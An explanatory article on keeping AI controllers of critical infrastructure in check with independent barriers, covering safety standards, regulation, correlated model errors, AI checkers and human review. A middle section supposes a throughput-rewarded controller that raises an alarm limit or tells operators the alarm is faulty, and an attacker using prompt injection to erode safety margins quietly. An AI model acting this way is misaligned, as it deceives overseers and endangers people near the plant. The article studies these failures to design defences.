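# Independent barriers for AI-controlled critical infrastructure

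## What an independent barrier is

An independent barrier is a person, device or rule that can stop a dangerous action by an AI system and keeps working when the AI system goes wrong. Operators of power grids, water works, payment systems and biological plants need such barriers once an AI controller (an AI system that chooses or issues commands) runs their equipment. The idea is much older than AI, and a storage tank can illustrate it.

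Suppose a water tank is ten metres high, and an AI controller runs the inlet pump to keep the level at eight metres. The controller reads the level from a single sensor, shows that reading on the operator's screen, and uses it for the overfill alarm, which should sound at nine metres. The water is rising one metre an hour when the sensor sticks at six metres. Two hours later the water reaches the target, but the controller still reads six metres and leaves the pump on. An hour after that the water passes nine metres, and the alarm stays silent because it relies on the same reading. The operator sees six metres on the screen and goes back to other work. The tank overflows four hours after the sensor stuck.

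On paper, this plant had a controller, a person watching a display, and an alarm, but all three depended on one sensor. A second alarm in the same software would not have prevented the spill. A float switch at nine and a half metres, wired directly to the pump's power supply, would have stopped the pump half an hour before the spill.

The principle follows from the case: a barrier protects against a failure only if it still works after that failure has happened. Independence means that a fault or action of the AI controller does not make the barrier more likely to fail. (Engineers put a number on that likelihood, the probability of failure on demand.)

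The tank example also shows that control, validation and shutdown should be kept separate. Control means choosing and sending the commands that keep the process where its owner wants it. Validation means checking that a reading or command is right, using evidence that the AI controller did not produce. The operator could have looked at a glass gauge on the tank wall, or compared the reported level with the volume on a separate flow meter. Shutdown means moving the process to a safe state, in which it can wait without causing serious harm. For the tank, that means turning the pump off. Turning off a hospital's electricity supply is not safe, so engineers have to choose the safe state for each plant. An AI controller can take on control, but problems arise when it also supplies the evidence for validation or holds the switch for shutdown.

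### From sensor to valve

Operational technology (OT) is the computers, controllers and networks that measure and move physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. In an automatic OT action, a sensor measures something, a piece of logic compares the measurement with a rule, and an actuator (a valve, a motor, a circuit breaker) moves. The logic often runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer close to the machine.

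A trip is the automatic action that brings a process to its safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. It needs its own complete chain, from the sensor through the logic to the valve or other device that acts on the process. Even with separate logic, the trip will fail if it relies on a stuck sensor or jammed valve that it shares with the control system.

Plants stack several barriers, called layers of protection. Around the tank these might be the ordinary control system, an alarm that calls the operator, a trip, and finally an overflow pipe into a walled basin, which needs no signal or electricity. *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) gives the order that process engineers prefer: eliminate the hazard, reduce it, store less of the dangerous material, and only then add independent layers and prepare for an emergency. Koelemij, a consultant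 with more than 45 years in process automation, notes that little of this has a counterpart in current AI safety work. Fine-tuning, output filters and red teaming shape what a model does but leave its capability in place.

The separation of control from shutdown comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with systems that must work correctly to protect people. IEC 61508, an international standard, sets general requirements for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions. IEC 61511 adapts them to process plants such as refineries and chemical works, where a safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, separate from the everyday control system. Nuclear engineers likewise separate the system that regulates a reactor from the protection system that shuts it down.

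Koelemij argues that a control system should not be its own final protection layer, because even a capable controller can receive bad data, respond too slowly or make the wrong move in abnormal conditions. He distinguishes AI safety, which is meant to make the controller trustworthy, from process safety, which is meant to keep the plant safe when the controller is not. His essay draws on experience and offers no incident data, but the rule is appealing largely because it does not depend on any claim about how good AI is. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) cites a 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies, ISO/IEC TR 5469, that applies the rule to AI and includes the use of non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

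### What AI does in these plants now

How much this matters today depends on how close AI gets to the equipment. This is usually described with the Purdue model, which sorts a plant's devices and networks by their distance from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) uses the model to show where AI sits. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it with the NSA, the FBI and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document numbers the levels from 0 to 5 and treats the top two as one, which leaves five rows.

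| Level | What sits there | Examples of AI use, after CISA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models for detecting anomalies, balancing loads, maintaining a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory control and operator screens for one process | Predictive models that warn of equipment faults |
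| 3 | Site-wide monitoring and data archives | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for workflows, analysis of OT and business data |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data that the plant has exported. The level 1 entry needs attention because a learned model that helps to maintain a safe state is already doing part of the shutdown system's job, next to the equipment.

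The voluntary guidance covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, and the agencies say owners may also apply it to older kinds of automation. The agencies are firmest about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. For other AI, CISA advises owners to limit active control without a human in the loop, and to keep failsafes that return the process to traditional automation or manual operation. The agencies leave the details of safe states and procedures to each sector. Koelemij, who is stricter, would let AI optimise, advise and coordinate, but never modify shutdown logic, change trip settings, suppress a safety function or bypass a safeguard.

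Closed-loop control, in which the AI's output moves equipment with no person in between, still seems to be the exception. Koelemij wrote in June 2026 that most industrial AI acts as an advisor, although he sees it becoming semi-autonomous. Sharma and Pursiainen describe AI in infrastructure mainly as a tool for monitoring, predictive maintenance and decision support. In the survey behind Deloitte's *AI in manufacturing*, 18% of participants reported using "physical AI" or closed-loop systems, against 42% for machine learning and 40% for generative and agentic AI. The 18% is a rough figure and probably overstates the use of closed-loop control, because the category also includes robots. The survey also describes factories, and utilities may well differ.

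According to CISA, some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. It says buyers should also expect devices whose AI can help modify control. An owner could therefore acquire an AI controller unintentionally through an equipment upgrade. CISA and its partner agencies advise owners to require vendors to disclose AI features in the contract, and to make sure they can disable those features.

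### Error, attack and disobedience

Koelemij wants the process to stay safe when the AI is "wrong, compromised, or no longer trustworthy". A barrier that protects against one of these problems can fail against another.

An AI controller can make errors without any malicious intent. Models become less accurate as a plant diverges from their training data, and language models sometimes invent plausible readings. Sharma and Pursiainen describe a harder case, in which developers typically design AI for uncertainty that statistics can represent, but infrastructure crises often arrive as cascades that nobody had modelled. The useful defence against such errors is a safeguard with different weaknesses, such as a sensor that works on another physical principle, a fixed limit, or a simpler controller that can take over. Because an honest mistake involves no attempt to get around the barrier, even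 a limit check that the AI controller could in theory alter will usually catch it.

An outside attacker can turn the AI controller into a tool by feeding it false sensor values, corrupting its training data, or using prompt injection, which means planting text that a language model then follows as an instruction. Koelemij's main worry is that the attack may show no obvious signs. The controller keeps the plant running while it nudges a target value, delays a repair and lowers the priority of an alarm. Each step is plausible, but together they use up the safety margin. A second sensor does not solve this problem if the attacker can reach it over the same network. Separate credentials and shutdown logic that the AI controller cannot access help limit the attacker's reach. CISA also recommends pushing data out of the OT network to the AI system, so that the AI system does not become a permanent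 route into that network.

A disobedient AI controller knows the true level and acts against its instructions without any outsider's involvement, because its training left it pursuing something other than what the operators asked for. Suppose its developers rewarded a tank controller for throughput, and the overfill alarm keeps interrupting it. The controller could improve its score by raising the alarm limit or by telling the operator that the alarm is faulty. To guard against this, a designer has to assume an opponent that knows the plant, holds valid credentials and writes the explanations that people read. The evidence for validation and the record of the controller's actions therefore have to come from systems it cannot write to.

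Of these problems, disobedience gets the least official attention. CISA's table lists ten AI risks, from poor data to overloaded operators, but none is a controller that works against its operators. The agencies say the table is not exhaustive.

The same float switch could serve in all these cases, but an engineer would have to check different things in each. The switch only needs to measure the level separately to guard against error, but it must be unreachable from the network to guard against attack. If the concern is disobedience, the engineer also has to check whether the controller could persuade somebody to disconnect it.

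Even a perfect trip can miss a problem, because it checks only one quantity against one limit. The slow slide that Koelemij describes could stay inside every limit for weeks, so a plant with good trips still needs validation. People cannot always provide that validation. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing loads on a power grid within milliseconds, where a human is too slow to act and safety has to come from the design of the system and its safeguards.

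### What the EU AI Act covers

European law already treats control and protection differently. The AI Act (European Union, 2024) classes AI systems as high-risk if they serve as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its infrastructure entry does not mention payment systems, trading venues or biological plants.

The key term is "safety component", which lawmakers have just redefined. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, defines it as a component whose purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or whose failure endangers them. AI that only optimises performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Under the recitals of the official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU)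 2026/1744* (2026), the provider determines the intended purpose.

An AI overfill alarm would clearly be a safety component. An AI controller that only fills the tank efficiently seems to be for optimisation, but whether its failure endangers anyone depends on what else can stop the pump. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page that draws on draft guidelines, applies the same reasoning in its examples. It places a maintenance tool for gas pipelines outside the high-risk class because the existing safety systems remain independently operational, and a grid demand forecaster outside it because other systems handle the core safety functions. A working barrier can therefore exempt the AI beside it from the strictest rules, so a company that overstates the separation has lighter duties even though its plant is more dangerous.

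The boundary is still blurry. The European Commission includes anomaly detection in the class if it supports decisions about grid stability or shutdown, but not if it only informs a human operator. The draft guidelines add the condition that the organisation using the system must be formally designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The same AI system at an undesignated water company would therefore fall outside the infrastructure category.

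The Act does not forbid full automation for systems inside the class. According to Sharma and Pursiainen's summary, people must be able to oversee the system, and the measures include, where relevant, built-in constraints that the system cannot override. A built-in constraint falls short of an independent barrier because it may share a sensor and software with the system it constrains.

These duties start on 2 December 2027, moved from 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. On McCann FitzGerald's reading, systems in use before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility that installs an AI safety component in 2026 and does not significantly change its design could therefore run it indefinitely without meeting these duties.

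## How shared dependencies weaken a barrier

Process engineers estimate how often an accident will happen using a method called layer of protection analysis. They multiply the number of times a year that something starts to go wrong by each barrier's probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the chance that the barrier does not work when needed.

Suppose an AI controller sends a dangerous command once in ten years, and the trip that should stop it has a PFD of 0.01. The accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one accident in 1,000 years.

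This is only valid if the trip is as likely to work during an AI failure as at any other time. Now suppose that 10% of the AI controller's failures also blind the trip, perhaps because one bad sensor reading causes both. The trip always fails in those cases and fails at its usual rate in the other 90%, so its real chance of failure is

0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109

and the accident comes about every 92 years. The trip itself is no worse than before, but the plant is about eleven times more dangerous than its paperwork suggests.

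Buying a better trip hardly helps. With a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the accident still happens about once every 99 years. Keeping the original trip and cutting the overlap from 10% to 1% extends the interval to about 500 years, so the money is better spent on separation.

Real analyses can contain an overlap that is easy to miss. E2G's *Engineering 101*, a primer by an engineering consultancy, works through the overfilling of a solvent tank. An operator forgets to stop a transfer about once in ten years, and an alarm that calls for an operator's response is given a PFD of 0.1, which leaves one overfill in 100 years. The company tolerates one in 10,000 years, so a new trip has to reduce the risk by another factor of 100. But if the operator who must respond to the alarm is the same distracted person who forgot to stop the transfer, the alarm's PFD is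 higher than 0.1.

IEC 61511, the process-plant standard, limits how much credit an ordinary control system can get for reducing risk. Ed Marszal, who has worked on the US committee for the standard since 1994, says in Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* that such a system counts for at most a tenfold reduction, and probably deserves no credit at all if its own failure started the event. By that logic, an AI controller's built-in overfill alarm would get no credit against the controller's own mistakes. The standard's committee still allowed two elements of one accident scenario to run through the same control system, because members thought a limit of one would be too restrictive.

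Multiplying the barriers' probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) also assumes that the dangerous command comes at a random time. If a trip is out of service for maintenance 1% of the time, a random fault has a 1% chance of occurring during that maintenance. An attacker or a disobedient AI controller that can see the maintenance schedule can wait until the trip is out of service, so the trip's PFD against such an opponent is close to 1.

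### Two channels and the beta factor

A common remedy for an unreliable trip is to install two trip channels, either of which can stop the process. Each channel fails at a rate λ, and nobody notices the failure until staff test the channel, which they do every T hours. On average, a failure occurs halfway between tests, so a single channel has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about λT/2. With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour (one failure in 57 years) and a yearly test (T = 8,760 hours), the PFD is about 0.0088.

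Two fully independent channels would do far better, with a PFD of (λT)²/3, or about 0.0001. In practice some events disable both, such as a flooded cabinet or a technician who sets both sensors wrongly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they use the beta factor, β, for the share of a channel's failures that hit both channels at once. The usual approximation is then

PFD = ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

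The squared part covers two separate failures that occur between the same two tests, and the rest covers shared failures. If β is 5%, the squared part is about 0.00009 and the shared part is 0.00044, which gives a total of about 0.00053. Shared failures contribute over 80% of that total, although they are only one in twenty of all failures.

A third identical channel would shrink the squared term almost to zero but leave the 0.00044 from shared causes unchanged. Doubling β to 10% would nearly double the total. This sensitivity is a problem because β is usually a judgement; most plants have too few double failures to measure it.

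The beta factor (β) suits hardware that breaks at random. Two copies of a program, however, fail on exactly the same input, so β is 100% for programming errors. Marszal says that a hot standby, a backup controller that runs alongside the main one, does not count as redundancy.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

If copies of a program are useless, separate teams could each write their own version and let the versions vote. The benefit of this method, called N-version programming, depends on the versions failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

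Knight and Leveson gave one specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine, who wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. To be accepted, a program had to pass 200 random tests, and each program got a different set so that the screening would not filter out shared faults. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the 241 results for each case with those of a well-tested reference program.

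The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. Yet two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, while independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that compares this experiment with a recent repeat. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

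About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so the distance of about 2,000 miles between the teams had not made them independent. Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one small application, and they accepted that several versions might still be more reliable than one, though less reliable than the independence calculation predicts.

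Why would people who never spoke make the same mistakes? Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a preprint on AI in software security, sets out the standard explanation, which is that some cases are hard for everybody. Let b be the chance that the builder makes an error on a particular case, and t the chance that the checker misses it. Averaged over all cases, the chance that an error gets through is

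average(b) × average(t) + covariance(b, t)

The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for the builder are also hard for the checker. Suppose half the cases are easy, with b and t both at 1%, and half are hard, with both at 19%. Each averages 10%, so multiplying the averages gives an undetected error in 1% of cases. The true figure is 1.81%, even though the builder and checker never influenced each other.

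### Can a second AI check the first?

An AI checker is attractive because it is cheap and fast and, unlike a float switch, can read a plan or a maintenance note. Its value depends on whether it shares the AI controller's errors and so misses the controller's bad commands. Researchers have studied this with exam questions, code and document reviews, so their results indicate a tendency but do not give a probability of failure on demand (PFD) for a plant.

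Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on three datasets: 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and 20 models rating 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. For the two sets of questions, they measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60% on Helm, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers, and 42% on Hugging Face, compared with 13%.

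Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors on both leaderboards. More worryingly, so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that linked the two. A buyer who chose these models because they came from different vendors would have gained almost no diversity.

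In the same paper, Kim and colleagues tested how this affects checking by using one model's answers in place of the answer key. The model overrated weaker models because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a better measure of similarity. Raw agreement is misleading, since two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. Their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

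CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A CAPA score of zero means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of this correlation reflects accuracy, because good models resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice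 version of the questions. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

Those results come from models of early 2025 or before, but work from 2026 mostly agrees. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. Across a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification needed the smallest circle that contains them.

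In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell below 30%.

Choosing a checker from another model family does not reliably prevent shared errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a large Qwen model shared more errors with a model from Google's Gemma family than with a smaller Qwen model, contrary to the researchers' expectations. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that using different model families did not consistently add diversity, and that retraining the same base model from a different random starting point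 added very little. Even using a different kind of AI may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models, though it tested only two decision models.

A checker can still be useful without being independent. Ron and colleagues found that having programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This comparison overstates the benefit a little, because one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and without it the average single program failed about 173 times. The worst group of three still failed 419 times. Voting could overrule a program that made a mistake alone, but it could not remove a mistake that most of the group shared.

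*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) provides better support. It tested recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as verifiers and found that their errors overlapped on average by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. One model was strict and invented requirements, while the others were lenient and sometimes overlooked missing steps. Low overlap does not mean the errors are independent, since two independent checkers that each err on 10% of items would share only about 5% of their combined errors.

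In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come as much from the second model being a better reviewer as from it being a different one. Song also discloses that the records of the same-model reviews are unverified, so this is weak evidence.

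A barrier that uses several models also depends on how the operator combines their opinions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote overrules a lone objection even when it is correct. A command check could instead let any objection stop the command, but with fifteen models it would probably refuse so many good commands that operators would switch it off.

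The evidence the checkers read may matter more than which models they are. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors relied on a source of evidence they shared. At equal safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%. So for the water tank, a second model reading the same stuck sensor adds very little, while a mediocre model with its own flow meter might add a lot.

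Operators can measure the overlap directly. Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the builder's own errors by its miss rate on errors that someone else planted. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. Suppose the builder is an AI controller that gets 1% of its commands wrong, and the checker misses 40% of those errors but only 5% of planted ones. The ratio is 8, and 0.4% of all commands are wrong but approved. The planted errors alone would have suggested 0.05%. Operators would need to repeat the measurement after every model update.

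On this evidence, an AI checker is worth adding as a filter, but it should get little or no credit in a safety calculation until someone has measured how often it misses that AI controller's errors. A fixed limit in simple hardware is easier to justify. As Ghanem points out, deterministic tools do not share a model's blind spots for the faults they cover, although they cover fewer kinds of fault.

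### A dependency inventory

An assessor can look for overlaps by listing everything that the AI controller and the barrier both need. *Control systems*, guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, defines independence partly as the ability to act without relying on common utilities. It lists shared power, wiring routes, rooms, maintenance procedures and personnel as things to examine. The guidance was written when parts of IEC 61508 were still drafts, so it does not mention cloud services or AI. The inventory here extends the same reasoning to them.

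Listing an item identifies only a possible overlap. Engineers can test whether the overlap matters through fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose and watching what happens.

| Shared item | How it can defeat the barrier | Fault to inject | The barrier passes if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor | AI controller and trip read the same wrong value | Freeze the shared reading, then raise the real level | The trip acts at its limit |
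| Power | One outage stops the controller, alarm and trip | Cut each shared supply in turn | The equipment moves to its safe state |
| Network | Heavy AI traffic delays the trip signal | Flood the AI controller's network, then unplug it | The trip responds in its normal time |
| Clock | A wrong time upsets timers or makes old readings look new | Shift the time source by an hour, then stop it | The trip acts on time and rejects old readings |
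| Identity service | One login opens both systems, or an outage locks out the operator | Try the AI controller's login on the trip, then switch the service off | The login fails, and the operator can still stop the process |
| Cloud | Controller and checker run at the same provider | Block every connection to the provider | The local trip and manual stop still work |
| Vendor | One faulty update reaches both products | Load the same faulty update into test copies of both | The trip rejects the update or still acts |
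| Maintenance staff | One technician sets two sensors wrongly in the same way | Plant an error in the calibration sheet for spare instruments | A second person catches it before either sensor returns to service |
| Training data | Controller and AI checker learned from records with the same gap | Show both a dangerous situation that the records lack | The checker refuses the dangerous command |
| AI that wrote both control and safety logic | Both programs contain the same misunderstanding | Have separate engineers plant faults in the control logic, and compare misses on these with misses on the AI's own faults | The two miss rates are similar and low |

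Engineers should inject the fault before creating the dangerous condition, because a trip with a dead sensor can look healthy until it is needed. For the tank, they would freeze the shared level reading at six metres on a test rig, raise the water past nine and a half metres, and time how long the pump takes to stop. They would then repeat the test while the AI controller is sending commands, in case its activity slows the trip. Tests on the live plant should wait for a planned shutdown or a period when another barrier is in place.

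Some entries cannot be tested just by disconnecting a cable. Two products with different brand names may contain the same base model or communications chip, so the assessor needs the vendors' component lists before choosing a fault to test. Shared training data is even harder to test for, because companies that build separate models often use the same public text. Ghanem suggests asking vendors to disclose how much their data overlaps and, if they won't, measuring how often their models fail on the same test cases.

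The hardest shared dependency to deal with is an AI that wrote both the control logic and the safety logic. If the specification gave a tank's height in feet and the AI read it as metres, the controller would aim for the wrong level, the trip would have the wrong limit, and tests written by the same AI would pass both. Separate sensors and processors would not prevent this. Checking the code against the specification would not catch a mistake in the specification itself. To catch such mistakes, Ghanem recommends a review by whoever owns the requirement, and including some deliberately wrong requirements to test whether the reviewers notice. Having people write the safety logic without using the AI's version would be simpler, although Knight and Leveson's experiment with students suggests that people will share some mistakes too.

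If a barrier passes 30 fault-injection tests in a row, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about one in ten such cases. Lowering that bound to one in a hundred takes about 300 passes in a row. These figures apply only to the kinds of fault that the engineers thought to inject. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

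The result of a failed test, by contrast, can be added directly to the accident estimate. Suppose the tests show that a bad time signal makes the AI controller overfill the tank and also freezes the trip. If the time signal goes bad once in 50 years, that path alone adds 0.02 accidents a year, twenty times the 0.001 originally calculated for the whole plant.

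## Human validation and the information it rests on

A person can notice problems that nobody wrote a rule for, which a fixed trip cannot do. People can also recognise a false alarm and keep the plant running. For that reason, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) think an operator can be a good protection layer, in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*. (An IPL is an independent protection layer.) Whether a person is independent of the AI controller depends on when they can act and what they can see.

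Under an approval rule, the AI controller proposes a command, which is carried out only if a person approves it. Sharma and Pursiainen call this human-in-the-loop and recommend it for high-consequence decisions, such as restoring service after an outage. Approval can prevent even very fast harm if the reviewer recognises the danger and the process can wait for a decision.

Supervision, or human-on-the-loop, lets the AI controller act while a person watches and can take over. This works only if the person can notice a problem, find its cause and respond faster than the problem develops. Bridges and colleagues want more than five minutes for a response from the control room, and more than ten if somebody has to go out into the plant. They also prefer the response to take at most half the time the process allows. A hazard that develops in under ten minutes is therefore too fast for a supervisor.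 The water tank takes an hour to go from its alarm level to overflowing, which gives a supervisor ample time.

Review after the action cannot prevent the first harm. It is better suited to slow problems, such as the gradual loss of safety margin that Koelemij describes, because reviewers can see a trend in a month of records that they could not see in any single command.

Human validation fails if the reviewer sees only what the AI controller supplies. Suppose the tank's controller requests approval to leave the pump on, and its screen shows a level of six metres, a forecast of eight metres in two hours, and a clear justification. The operator confirms that the justification fits the forecast and that the forecast fits the level. But all three are based on the same stuck sensor, so they would agree even if the level were wrong. Because the operator is only comparing the AI's outputs with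 each other, checking more carefully would only make them more confident. CISA advises operators to ask for documented reasoning, but considers it an open question whether explainability tools are good enough for operational technology.

### The light at Three Mile Island

The best-known example of this problem, which did not involve AI, is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The plant had a relief valve on its pressurizer, the tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. The valve was supposed to open when the pressure rose too high and close when it fell. After it stuck open about a year before the accident, the plant installed an indicator light in the control room. According to the President's Commission that investigated the accident, the light showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the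 valve, not whether the valve had closed.

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Within about eight seconds, pressure in the reactor system rose, the relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down, all as designed. Five seconds later, the pressure had dropped far enough that the valve should have closed. A light showed that the power that had opened the valve was off, so the operators assumed the valve was shut, but it had stuck open and stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of cooling water, over a third of the total, escaped through the valve and another drain line.

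The operators then weakened a barrier that was working. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps had automatically started pumping about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the system. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rising and took this to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, so they shut down one pump and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute. The level was misleading, because steam soon formed in the reactor and pushed more water into the pressurizer. Investigators concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

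Better evidence was available. The pipe leading away from the valve reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But the operators were used to readings around 200°F because of a slight leak, and the shift supervisor put the higher temperature down to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. Eleven minutes into the accident, an alarm signalled high water at the bottom of the reactor building. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the printer that logged them eventually fell more than two hours behind.

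Shortly after 6 a.m., a representative of the reactor's manufacturer asked on a conference call whether the backup valve in the same line was closed. Somebody closed it at 6:22, although witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was. The leak stopped, but the top of the core was probably already out of the water. The light was only part of the cause of the accident, because poor training also contributed heavily.

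An AI controller can easily reproduce the problem with that light. An agent that reports a valve as closed because its command returned no error is reporting the signal it sent, without information about the valve itself.

### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer needs a measurement of the result, from an instrument with its own wiring and a display that the AI controller cannot alter. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) called on plants to display the positions of relief and safety valves in the control room, as its *Task IID: Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* records. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, evaluated a way to do this with sound. Sensors similar to microphones, attached to the outside of the valve or a nearby pipe, pick up the noise of escaping steam without relying on the command signal. That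 noise is much louder than the background noise around a closed valve.

The raw value should appear next to the AI controller's claim, with its units and the time of the reading. At Three Mile Island, some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, where they were of little use to busy operators. CISA suggests building AI monitoring into the screens operators already use, which is convenient. The separate measurement must still reach the screen by its own route, and the AI controller must not choose which raw values appear.

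The AI controller should also state in advance what it expects to happen, specifically enough for a reviewer to check. A reviewer can compare "the level will rise by half a metre in 30 minutes" with the gauge, but "filling is proceeding normally" is too vague to check this way. The shift supervisor at Three Mile Island expected the hot pipe to take some time to cool, but set no time limit. If he had written down that it should be below 200°F within, say, 15 minutes, the reading would have contradicted his prediction and he would have had to explain why.

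This works only if the prediction, its margin of error and its deadline are recorded before the command runs, in a place the AI controller cannot edit. If the prediction fails, the reviewer should approve no further commands for that equipment until someone finds the cause. Checking predictions is better at exposing a mistaken AI controller than a disobedient one, which could accurately forecast the result of a harmful command. The reviewer therefore still has to decide whether the predicted result is acceptable.

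Predictions can also get lost at a change of shift. The UK's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* calls for outgoing staff to pass on, verbally and in writing, which trips are disabled, which control systems are bypassed and which transfers are still running. A plant with an AI controller should also include in the handover any predictions that are not yet due to be checked. Otherwise the next reviewer may approve a follow-up command without knowing that the predicted effect of the previous one is still unconfirmed.

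### How people respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice over other evidence, or to take the absence of alerts as a sign that all is well, as operators did before the 2003 blackout in North America. Because of this bias, even a reviewer with a good independent gauge may not use it.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested students in a simple flight simulation. All of them had gauges that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while students with only the gauges noticed 97% of the same events. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

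Experience helps people reject wrong AI suggestions, but not reliably. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the rate fell from 82% to just under 50%.

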